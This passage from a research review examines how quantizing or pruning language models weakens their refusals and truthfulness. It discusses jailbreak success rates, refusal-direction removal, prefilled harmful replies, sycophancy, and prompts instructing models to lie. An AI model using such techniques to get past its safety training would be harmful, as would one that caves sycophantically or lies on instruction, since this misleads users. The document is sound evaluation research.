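The test prompts also differed. Kadadekar tested refusals with plain harmful requests from AdvBench. A well-trained model refuses nearly all of these, so its refusal rate has little room to rise. Kaya's jailbreak prompts already got past the intact Llama 45% of the time, so their success rate had room to rise or fall. Chen and colleagues made their tests harder by instructing some models, in the system prompt, to always do what the user asked.

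The scoring method can affect a measured refusal rate more than quantization does. For one Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's phrase search and model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Copies that refused less often also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways, which makes a fixed list of phrases less reliable for those copies. Phrase searches are not always inaccurate, however. When Chen and colleagues rescored their 4-bit Llama-2 with a trained classifier instead of a phrase search, the attack success rate changed only from 42.4% to 41.5%.

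A model judge's labels can also differ from a person's. On Kaya's prefilled test, harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 points according to human labels, with a wide margin of error. Most of the differences were in replies that the 128-token limit had cut off. The person labelling them counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge usually did so only if the harmful content itself appeared.

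Sampling adds further variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that the rate at which safety labels flipped for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. One explanation, given in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), is that at high temperatures a model more often picks tokens that lead away from the refusal it would otherwise have given. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing the sampling settings weakened Llama-2's refusals more than quantizing the model did.

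Counting changed answers can make harmless rounding look damaging. Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different label from the original model on 3% to 10% of the prefilled requests, but the differences went in both directions and the overall rates hardly changed.

### Can protecting some weights bring refusals back?

In a repair experiment, the reverse of a removal experiment, researchers restore or protect some of the weights affected by rounding or pruning and check whether the weakened refusals return.

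Patel and colleagues tried this with pruning. They recorded which channels were most active on harmful prompts and which on harmless ones. When a new batch of prompts produced activity closer to the harmful pattern, their method kept the 30% of channels most active on harmful prompts and chose the other channels to keep as usual. With 30% of the channels pruned, this raised refusal rates in all three models tested. In the model that gained most, the refusal rate was 0.57, compared with 0.38 for ordinary Probe Pruning and 0.32 for random pruning.

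This is weak evidence that the protected channels are specific to refusal. They made up more than two fifths of the channels kept. Like weights with high Wanda scores on refusals, they may be just as active on everything else. Patel and colleagues could have checked this by protecting an equal number of channels active on harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues repaired models quantized with AWQ by ranking the weights by SNIP score, keeping the top ones at 16 bits and rounding only the rest. At the sampling setting where AWQ did the most damage, this lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the full-precision model's 25.1%. In Gemma-7B, it lowered the rate from 17.9% to 11.1%, close to the original model's 10.4%.

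The other repair retrains the quantized model. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues collected one answer from the full-precision model and one from the quantized copy, then used preference training to make the copy favour the full-precision answer. They updated only the weights with the highest SNIP scores and re-ranked the weights during training. The table shows the results for 4-bit Llama-2 at different shares of updated weights.

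| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | Chat quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as fixing only the safety-critical weights, but a full repair required updating about 60% of the model's weights. Updating 20% achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement, but 20% is still many times the 2% to 3% that Wei and colleagues removed to end refusals. The study's default share is also 60%. If Chen and colleagues used it for the AWQ repair too, more than half the weights were not rounded to 4 bits, and the model would be expected to behave more like the original.

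The repair also doesn't separate safety from general ability. Chat quality rose along with safety, and the SNIP ranking did not exclude weights that matter for ordinary tasks. The study compares different shares of top-ranked weights but doesn't test an equal share of randomly chosen ones, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributed.

Even if restoring very few weights repaired refusal, that would not prove that refusal sits in them. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying, and the margin is 6 in the intact model. Rounding errors in the early layers reduce the margin by 4, and errors in the late layers reduce it by another 4, so it falls to -2 and the model complies. Restoring the original weights in either group of layers raises the margin to 2, and the model refuses again. A researcher who restored only the late layers might conclude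 that the damage was there, although restoring the early layers would have worked equally well.

Retraining is even harder to interpret, because it can create a new way of refusing instead of repairing the old one. Wei and colleagues similarly suspected that training can create new routes around refusal.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, did not select any weights to protect. They quantized both the weights and the activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than quantizing weights alone. Before rounding, their method multiplies each weight matrix W by a matrix T and the incoming activations X by its inverse:

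WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

This leaves the output exactly as it was, but changes which numbers the model has to round. Earlier methods choose T to keep the quantized model's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues instead chose it to minimize

KL(chat model, quantized model) − 0.75 × KL(base model, quantized model),

where KL measures how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. Minimizing this draws the quantized model towards the chat model and away from the base model, which had no safety training. The second term covers only the 500 tokens, out of about 128,000, whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models.

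On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% before quantization, 57.5% after quantization with the best earlier method and 60.1% with the new one. The gains in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B were under one point. Changing the number of tokens in the second term could move the Llama-3.1 score by more than a point, so small differences may be noise.

SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusals. When Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to the Llama model with its refusal direction removed, that model scored 73.9%, the same as the intact model. Wee and colleagues measured attack success only for Qwen2-7B, the model on which their method did best. They adjusted matrices throughout the network, so the improvement doesn't show where refusal sits. It does suggest that engineers can avoid some of the safety loss at 4 bits by changing how they round the weights, without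 first finding which weights matter for refusal.

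## Does a change after compression show where refusal sits?

Ordinary compression changes weights in every layer at once, so a fall in refusals afterwards is weak evidence about which layers or components refusals depend on. Looking inside the compressed model for what changed hasn't worked well so far, because the internal measures researchers have tried don't reliably separate copies that lost refusals from copies that kept them. The best-controlled study found that a change in refusals can come from the particular rounding errors in one compressed copy, and that random errors of the same size have no consistent effect.

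### The refusal direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They pruned half the weights in some copies, either by removing the smallest or by using Wanda scores, and quantized others with AWQ or the 8-bit method LLM.int8(). For Wanda, they tried both refusals and everyday instructions as calibration data.

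Chhabra and Khalili found that one direction still controlled refusal in every compressed copy of the model. Removing it made the copies answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They then compared each copy's direction with the original model's. They measured attack success only for the pruned copies.

| Model and compression | Cosine similarity to original direction | Attack success, plain | Attack success, with suffix |
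|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, none | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda on everyday instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-2, either quantization method | 0.996 | not measured | not measured |
| Llama-3, none | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda on everyday instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |
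| Llama-3, either quantization method | 0.99 | not measured | not measured |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning harms safety more than quantization does because it changes the refusal direction, but their results fit this explanation poorly. For both models, the Wanda copy whose refusal direction had moved further was the safer of the two, probably because Wanda had kept the weights that were most active during refusals. The copy made by removing the smallest weights does fit the explanation, since its refusal direction was the least similar to the original and attacks on it succeeded most often. But that copy was also more damaged in general, averaging about 54% on five ordinary tests, compared with 61% for the Llama-2 copy pruned with everyday instructions. Some of the other changes are tiny, such as a rise from 16% to 17%, which is one request out of the 100 tested.

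The low similarities may also come partly from where the researchers measured. Their search picks the best layer and token position separately for each copy. It chose the last token of the prompt in the intact Llama-2, but a token four places earlier in all three pruned copies. Zhao and colleagues found that directions from the end of the request and the end of the prompt had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in an unaltered Llama-2. Of the five pruned copies, only Llama-3 with everyday instructions kept both the original layer and the original position, and it had the highest similarity. Measuring both models at the same place would be fairer, but even then a low similarity would not prove that the old mechanism had gone, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that control refusal in the same model.

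The original direction still seems to matter after pruning. When Chhabra and Khalili strengthened what one layer writes along it by 1% to 2%, most kinds of attack succeeded less often. In the Llama-2 copy pruned with refusals, plain attack success fell from 17% to about 10%. That is a difference of only seven requests, though, and the result would have been more convincing if they had compared it with strengthening a random direction.

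The comparison between pruning and quantization is uneven too, because pruning changes the weights more. If a matrix's weights follow a normal distribution, removing the smallest half changes the matrix by about 27% of its norm. Kaya measured the change from ordinary 4-bit rounding at about 9%. This difference alone may explain why pruning moves the direction further.

A compressed copy can also refuse much less often even though its refusal direction barely changes. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) covers 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies of six models, apparently from Kadadekar's audit. Every copy's refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, measured at the same depth in each model. One of these was the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points.

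Banterhearts also checked the neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. On average, quantization disturbed these neurons 1.4 times as much as others, but the ratio was no higher in the copies that had lost refusals than in those counted as unaffected. Only two of the 11 copies were in the unaffected group, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

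### What an 8-bit copy changes

Researchers need to know how much refusals vary when nothing important has changed before they can attribute a change in refusals to compression. Kaya measured this with 8-bit copies in the November 2026 study of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

In the first test, the models continued replies to 562 harmful requests. The first eight tokens of each reply were prefilled from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. In the second test, the models replied to 400 jailbreak prompts without any prefilled tokens. A judge model assessed whether each reply did what the user had asked.

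Each original model always picked its most likely next token, and when Kaya reran 100 prefilled requests on two of the models, they produced exactly the same text. The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their prefilled replies were identical to the originals' replies. Some of the judge's labels also changed, though the overall rates did not. Many prefilled replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny change early in the reply can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

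At 4 bits, about twice as many labels changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, 104 prefilled requests got a different label, split evenly between changes from harmless to harmful and the reverse. In Qwen2.5-3B, 101 requests got a different label, and 68 of those changed from harmless to harmful. The number of changed labels was almost the same in both models, but only Qwen became more likely to give harmful answers. When Kaya let the models pick less likely tokens at random, two runs of the same unquantized model disagreed on 15% to 19% of requests.

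Qwen's rate of harmful replies rose 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33) by Kaya's own labels and 6.2 points by the judge's. Llama's compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell 10.3 points because it switched from complying to refusing on 54 prompts and from refusing to complying on 13.

Kaya had first seen the Llama effect on a separate set of 200 prompts, and it replicated on the 400 new ones. But an apparent 10-point rise in compliance in Qwen3-4B shrank to 3.8 points, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

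### Other errors of the same size

Any weight change of this size might make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant. To test this, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount in other patterns.

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.237 rounds to 0.25, an error of +0.013. The mirror copy subtracts this error instead of adding it, which gives 0.224. Doubling the error gives 0.263, and halving it gives 0.2435. In a shuffled copy, the weight receives another weight's error from its group of 64. If that error is -0.031, the weight becomes 0.206. A Gaussian copy uses random noise, scaled so that the total error in each row of a matrix is as large as before.

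| Errors added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Twice the real errors | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Mirror | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Across the six random copies, compliance changed by an average of +0.4 percentage points for Qwen and -1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the real errors on compliance grew almost in proportion to their size and changed sign when Kaya reversed them.

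This is roughly what we would expect if each error has a small effect of its own. The change in compliance is then approximately

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + ... + gₙeₙ,

where e₁ is the error in the first weight and g₁ is how strongly compliance responds to that weight. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. After a shuffle, positive and negative terms tend to cancel, though not exactly, so a single random copy can still move a model by several points.

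A single copy of a model with random noise added is a poor control for compression, because the result can depend on the draw of noise. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports an example that measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions rather than refusal. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 35.1% after 4-bit rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% after two draws of random noise of the same size. Rounding looks more harmful than noise when compared with only the first draw, and less harmful when compared with only the second.

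Kaya classifies both shifts as specific to the rounding errors, but the evidence is stronger for Qwen. In Llama, the three shuffled copies averaged -4.8 points, nearly half the real effect, while the Gaussian ones averaged +2.5. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, produced errors almost unrelated to the default ones (a cosine similarity of 0.07) and still lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points, so Llama may have some tendency to refuse more after several kinds of rounding. Neither AWQ nor Q4_K_M produced a significant change, so this is not a general response to quantization. The mirror copies are also weak evidence on their own. Both clearly differed from the real 4-bit copies, but neither differed significantly from the original model.

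The shifts also depended on the test. When Kaya gave the models the jailbreak prompts and prefilled their replies with "Sure, here is", neither model showed a significant change.

A loss of general ability doesn't explain the results either. Of the three models, Llama had the largest shift, although its predictions of ordinary text worsened the least. Half the real errors barely affected those predictions but lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. MXFP4 damaged Qwen's predictions more than any other working format did, but it didn't make Qwen's prefilled replies more harmful.

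Kaya also measured how far each copy's activations lay along the original refusal direction just before the copy generated its next token. Shifts along this direction matched changes in refusal for some copies but not others. The real errors moved Qwen's activations away from refusal and Llama's slightly towards it, and the mirror errors did the opposite. But one Gaussian copy and the MXFP4 copy moved Qwen's activations nearly as far without making it more compliant. The ordinary 4-bit copy moved them even further on the jailbreak prompts, where Qwen's behaviour did not change significantly. In Llama, doubling the errors caused the largest rise in refusals while moving activations away from refusal. Kaya measured only one direction at one point, so later layers or other directions could account for the difference.

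### Finding a layer

The sum above also shows why Kaya's experiment can't locate refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, a total of -10 points could come from a single layer, from all 28 contributing about -0.36 each, or from one layer contributing -25 and the others a combined +15. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to add the real errors to one layer at a time and compare the result with that of adding shuffled errors to the same layer.

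Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, did test layers individually, though they rounded activations instead of weights. While a model writes, it stores vectors called keys and values that its attention heads computed for earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The researchers rounded these vectors to 3 bits in one layer at a time, leaving the other layers unchanged, and counted how many of the model's original refusals turned into compliance.

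In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone ended 68.8% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding the most sensitive layer ended 23.5%, and 33 of the 48 layers each ended more than 10% when rounded alone. Those losses add up to well over 100%, so rounding different layers must have ended many of the same refusals. Mistral-7B fell between the two. Rounding its most sensitive layer ended 34.2% of refusals, and 12 of its 32 layers each ended more than 10%.

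These results identify sensitive layers, but refusal doesn't necessarily sit in them. When the researchers rounded the vectors in every layer of Qwen to 6 bits, its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, so the first layer may just be where rounding breaks that model. General damage is a less likely explanation for Mistral, which lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But Mistral is one of the models in which no single layer stood out.

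The damage to a layer also depends on the quantizer. Suppose one channel of the stored vectors has values spanning a range of 14 and another has values spanning a range of 1. Three bits divide the larger range into seven steps of 2, so if both channels share that scale, almost all the variation in the smaller one disappears. If refusals depend on information in the smaller channel, they fail. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou gave every channel its own scale, the loss of refusals at Mistral's most sensitive layer shrank by 77%, so the layer had looked important partly because the rounding there was crude.

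In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the same researchers call this kind of quantization a "controlled probe" of where refusal directions are located. It is a much better probe than compressing a whole model. But adding random noise of equal size to each layer would help show whether a layer matters for refusal or just has weights that are hard to round accurately.

### Which refusals break?

Some refusals are easier to break than others, wherever the damage occurs. A refusal fails when the model's margin, its score for refusing minus its score for complying, drops below zero. One simple account is that quantization adds random noise to the margin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a refusal with a margin of 1 fails about 31% of the time, and one with a margin of 6 fails about 0.1% of the time.

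Razan and Shivam (2026) compared this account with real 4-bit errors, using the first token of each reply. According to Kaya's summary, the weakest refusals were the ones that broke, but quantization changed more decisions than random noise in the weights predicted. For other kinds of decision, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that the noise account worked well for reward models, which score answers during training, but failed for a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B used as a judge. The account predicted that 23.6% of the judge's decisions would change, but 37.6% did.

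Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models and proposed that quantization mostly shrinks margins. Their formula is approximately

new margin = c × old margin + b.

Multiplying by c = 0.5 and adding b = -1 turns a margin of 6 into 2 and a margin of 1 into -0.5, so only the weaker refusal fails. The failure requires the shift b, because multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign. Shrinking alone would leave every refusal in place but make each one easier for a jailbreak or further damage to overturn.

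There is some evidence that compression shrinks the margin between a model's first and second choices. *HiFA4* (2026) reports that 4-bit attention narrowed this margin, even on questions the model still answered correctly.

On any of these explanations, the refusals that fail first are usually the weakest, and damage to many different parts of a model could make them fail. This would explain why so many layers of Yi-1.5-9B seemed to matter. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to make their largest errors on the same ordinary texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. This may be compatible with Kaya's results, because which inputs are vulnerable may depend mainly on the original model, while which way borderline replies move depends on the compressed copy.

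### Does the model still recognize danger?

Quantization could weaken refusals by making a model worse at recognizing harm, or by disrupting later steps while leaving recognition intact. *Silent Alarm* proposes a way to distinguish these cases before the model writes anything.

The method estimates how a small change in the residual stream at each layer would affect the final layer, and uses this to list the 100 words the layer most strongly promotes. It then counts how many of these words are on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and adds up the counts across layers. The recognition score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two dangerous prompts have totals of 5 and 2, and two harmless ones have totals of 1 and 3, the dangerous prompt has the higher total in three of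 the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers compared 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words. The table shows five of their six models, before and after 4-bit quantization.

| Model | Recognition score | Replies graded harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975, 0.975 | 2.2%, 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895, 0.854 | 20.4%, 18.8% |
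| Qwen3-4B | 0.973, 0.969 | 4.8%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979, 0.973 | 6.7%, 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593, 0.679 | 90.4%, 87.5% |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed the recognition score by at most 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B had a noticeably lower score but gave slightly fewer harmful replies. The recognition score therefore didn't predict whether harmful replies would increase or decrease, at least over these small differences.

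The score also mixes recognizing harm with preparing to refuse, because the word list includes terms for both. This matters most for the Qwen3-4B model whose refusal direction was removed. *Silent Alarm* treats its low score as a failure to recognize danger, but the model may have lost mainly the vocabulary of refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and models that Orgad and colleagues had pruned could still identify harmful requests. *Silent Alarm* also suggests that 4-bit rounding partly restored the model's refusals by erasing some of the edit that had removed them. The share of harmful replies fell by about three percentage points after rounding, but a search for refusal phrases found none before or after.

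In four of the six models, the layers where dangerous and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart stayed almost the same after 4-bit quantization. Like an accurate probe, this result shows where the information is readable, but refusals may not depend on it there. The researchers make the same point. They also report that a 4-bit model's behaviour changed noticeably when they restored the original weights in a few layers, which they had chosen using the refusal direction, not the recognition score.

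## What happens to honesty when parts are removed or compressed?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually has little effect on how well it tells true statements from false ones. Pruning half its weights does more harm, but it also harms many other abilities, so neither result shows where honesty sits in the network. Experiments on specific attention heads and neurons come closer to locating it. In one, removing 20 neurons stopped a small model from giving in when users disputed its answers. However, the test had only 30 questions, and removing similar neurons stopped the model from correcting users' mistakes.

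### Truthful, honest or agreeable

A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true, even if that is wrong. TruthfulQA includes a question about what happens when you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the body harmlessly, but according to an old wives' tale, a watermelon will grow in your stomach.

| What the model represents as true | What it answers | Truthful? | Honest? |
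|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds are harmless | Harmless | Yes | Yes |
| Seeds are harmless | A watermelon grows | No | No |
| A watermelon grows | A watermelon grows | No | Yes |
| A watermelon grows | Harmless | Yes | No |

TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, so it mainly measures truthfulness. A model that believes a common myth gets the same score as one that repeats the myth while representing it as false. To measure honesty, researchers also need evidence of what the model represents as true, such as the output of a probe or the model's answer to a neutral version of the question.

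Sycophancy means agreeing with users to please them. Some forms have little to do with facts, such as overpraising a user's work. In others, a model repeats a user's mistake or drops its answer when the user asks "are you sure?" *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) focuses on the form in which a model changes a correct, verifiable answer to match a user's false opinion. This is also dishonest if the model still represents the original answer as true.

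### How a broken model can look truthful

In the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, a judge decides whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model could score 100% for truth by giving that reply to every question.

Xu and colleagues came across a less obvious version of this problem when they removed the smallest 60% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, the base model without chat training. The share of true answers rose from 37.6% to 61.1%. The share of informative answers fell from 92.7% to 41.5%, and the share that were both fell from 30.2% to 16.0%. Simple subtraction gives the rest of the breakdown:

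| Kind of answer | Intact | 60% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 30.2% | 16.0% |
| True but uninformative | 7.4% | 45.1% |
| False but informative | 62.5% | 25.5% |
| False and uninformative | about 0% | 13.4% |

The model gave fewer false answers mainly because fewer of its answers had any content. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 5.5 to 1,916, so it could hardly write English.

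Counting only answers that are both true and informative helps, but it isn't a complete safeguard. When Xu and colleagues pruned Tülu-2-13B in the same way, by deleting its smallest weights, the share of such answers rose from 56.8% to 66.7%, even though the model became worse at predicting text. Pruning the same number of weights with Wanda lowered the share to 29.1%. Deleting the smallest weights is unlikely to have made the model more truthful, so the classifiers that scored the answers may have misjudged text from a damaged model.

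The effect of pruning can also differ a lot between two versions of the same model. Pruning half the weights of the published Tülu-2-7B with SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, lowered its share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 49.7% to 37.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained their own version from the same base model and data, and the same pruning lowered its score only from 57.7% to 57.5%. We therefore can't conclude much from the TruthfulQA score of a single compressed copy.

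The broader pattern, that compressed models give fewer true and informative answers, is more believable. In Tülu-2-13B, pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda lowered the share of such answers from 56.8% to 54.0%, and pruning half lowered it to 43.0%. Three quantized copies scored between 50.4% and 55.6%.

### Quantized models judging statements

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False". The statements covered six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and the meanings of Spanish words. Some were simple claims, some were negated with "not", and others joined two claims with "and" or "or". A separate set of 4,450 statements tested common knowledge, including popular misconceptions. The table shows accuracy for three of the models. Guessing would score about 50%.

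| Model and precision | Simple | Negated | Joined with "and" | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits, one codebook | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits, two codebooks | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
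| Qwen2.5-14B, 16 bits | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 95.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 16 bits | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2 bits, one codebook | 97.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 75.4% |

Most 4-bit copies stayed within a few points of the original. The clear exception was the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on statements joined with "and". The GPTQ copy of the same model lost nothing, so the damage came from that particular copy or method, not from 4-bit precision alone. Refusals varied similarly between copies with equal precision.

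Fu and colleagues also tested two 2-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed with AQLM, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from learned lists called codebooks. One copy uses a single long codebook and the other adds together entries from two short ones, but they take up about the same space. In the paper's table, the copy with two codebooks did no better than guessing on negated statements. In the text, however, Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the other copy and say that using two codebooks repaired the damage. The table is probably right, since the copy with two codebooks also did worse on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

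Larger models seem to lose less when compressed. At 2 bits, Llama-3.1-70B lost at most 4 points on any of the four kinds of statement in the table, while a Mistral model with 7 billion weights dropped from 86.2% to 52.7% on negated statements.

Uninformative answers also complicate the open-ended TruthfulQA results. The 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B with one codebook gave true answers almost as often as the original (59.7% against 60.1%), but it gave informative answers more often (44.2% against 27.5%). Fu and colleagues multiply these two shares to get an overall score, which rose from 16.5% to 26.4%. On the multiple-choice version, the same copy picked the best answer less often than the original (31.9% against 38.6%). For open-ended questions, the models were prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and the original may have followed this instruction more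 often.

Multiplying the shares also gives a poor estimate of how many answers are both true and informative. For Xu and colleagues' pruned Llama-2, the product is 61.1% × 41.5%, or 25.4%, but the actual figure was 16.0%. The product would be right only if informative answers were as likely to be true as uninformative ones.

A model compressed to 2 bits seems to keep some of the information needed for better answers. DoLa, a method that chooses words by comparing the predictions of different layers, raised another multiple-choice score from 58.7% to 66.5% in the original Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.7% to 64.4% in the copy with one codebook. This reduced the gap from 7 points to 2 without restoring any weights.

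### When a prompt tells the model to lie

Fu and colleagues also put an instruction before each statement. One was "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." Another was to be honest, and a third was only to judge whether the statement was correct. Each also had five rewordings, making 18 instructions in all.

Fu and colleagues found that models gave stable, mostly accurate answers under honest and neutral instructions, but often answered wrongly when told to lie. Quantization didn't create this weakness. Although their abstract describes quantized models as "very susceptible" to misleading prompts, they report severe instability at full precision (16 bits) as well as at 4 and 2 bits.

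To find out whether the models still represented the truth, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream just before the answer. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. In both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ copy, accuracy rose through the lower layers and levelled off near 100%, whether the model was told to lie or to be honest.

The models' answers can also be evidence that they still distinguish true from false. If a model is told to lie and its accuracy falls to near zero, it is labelling almost every true statement "False" and almost every false one "True". This is good evidence that it can tell them apart, because guessing would get about half right. If accuracy only falls to around 50%, the evidence is not good, since the instruction may just have made the model's answers erratic.

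The model may not use the information that a probe can read, as with Wei and colleagues' probes for refusal, so the probes don't prove that the model "knows" it is lying. The model also encoded the truth less cleanly when instructed to lie, with its activations for true and false statements overlapping more.

Instructing a model to lie is a useful way to produce false answers when it has the right ones. But the model is also following an instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence about deception that no one asked for.

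### Reading truth in a pruned model

Pruning does more damage to these probes. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Wanda and trained new probes on the pruned model. The model read true and false statements, and the probes had to tell them apart from the residual stream at layer 12, counting from zero. The paper calls this "lie detection", although the model wasn't lying.

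The table gives average accuracy over 12 sets of statements for four kinds of probe. Logistic regression is a standard classifier. Difference in means works as it did for the refusal direction, but compares true statements with false ones. The truth-and-polarity probe also takes into account whether a statement contains "not". The unsupervised probe is trained without labels to find a direction along which a statement and its negation are opposites.

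| Probe | Intact | Half pruned, evenly | Half pruned, sparing separable layers | Half pruned, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Difference in means | 90.2% | 74.9% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Truth and polarity | 93.2% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 87.9% |
| Unsupervised | 82.2% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 60.2% |

Pruning made truth harder to detect with probes. The researchers trained new probes after pruning, so the drop isn't just a mismatch between an old probe and a changed model.

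The model also got worse at other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 60.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and from 79.0% to 61.3% on a set of arithmetic word problems. These losses are at least as large as those of most of the probes, so the results don't suggest that pruning damages the model's handling of truth more than its other abilities.

The third and fourth columns of results concern where in the model true and false statements are separated. To measure the separation at each layer, Fu and colleagues divided the variance between the two groups by the variance within them. For example, suppose that true statements have values of 4 and 6 in one dimension, and false ones have values of 0 and 2. The group averages are 5 and 1, each 2 away from the overall average of 3, so the variance between groups is 4. Each value is 1 away from its group's average, so the variance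 within groups is 1 and the ratio is 4. Averaged over all dimensions, this ratio was highest around layers 10 to 15, however heavily the researchers pruned the model.

Fu and colleagues pruned those layers more lightly and the other layers more heavily, keeping the total at 50%. This should have helped the probes if truth were represented in those layers, but they did slightly worse than after pruning all layers equally. For logistic regression, the difference is well within the noise. The truth-and-polarity probe gave much steadier results, and it lost 1.2 points in this model, 1.8 in Llama-2-13B and 2.1 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

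Activations at layer 12 depend only on the weights up to that layer, so pruning later layers can't affect the probe. The extra damage must have come from heavier pruning in the early layers, which outweighed the benefit of sparing the layers just before the probe. True and false statements may be easiest to separate in the middle of the network because of processing in the early layers.

The combined method fits this explanation. It still favours the separable middle layers, but in the first ten layers it uses pruning levels from an existing method that protects layers with unusually important weights. All four probes improved, but some of the gain may have come from moving pruning to later layers, where a probe at layer 12 can't detect the damage. Reading the probes at a late layer, or checking whether the model's own answers improved by as much, would help rule this out.

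### Changing chosen attention heads

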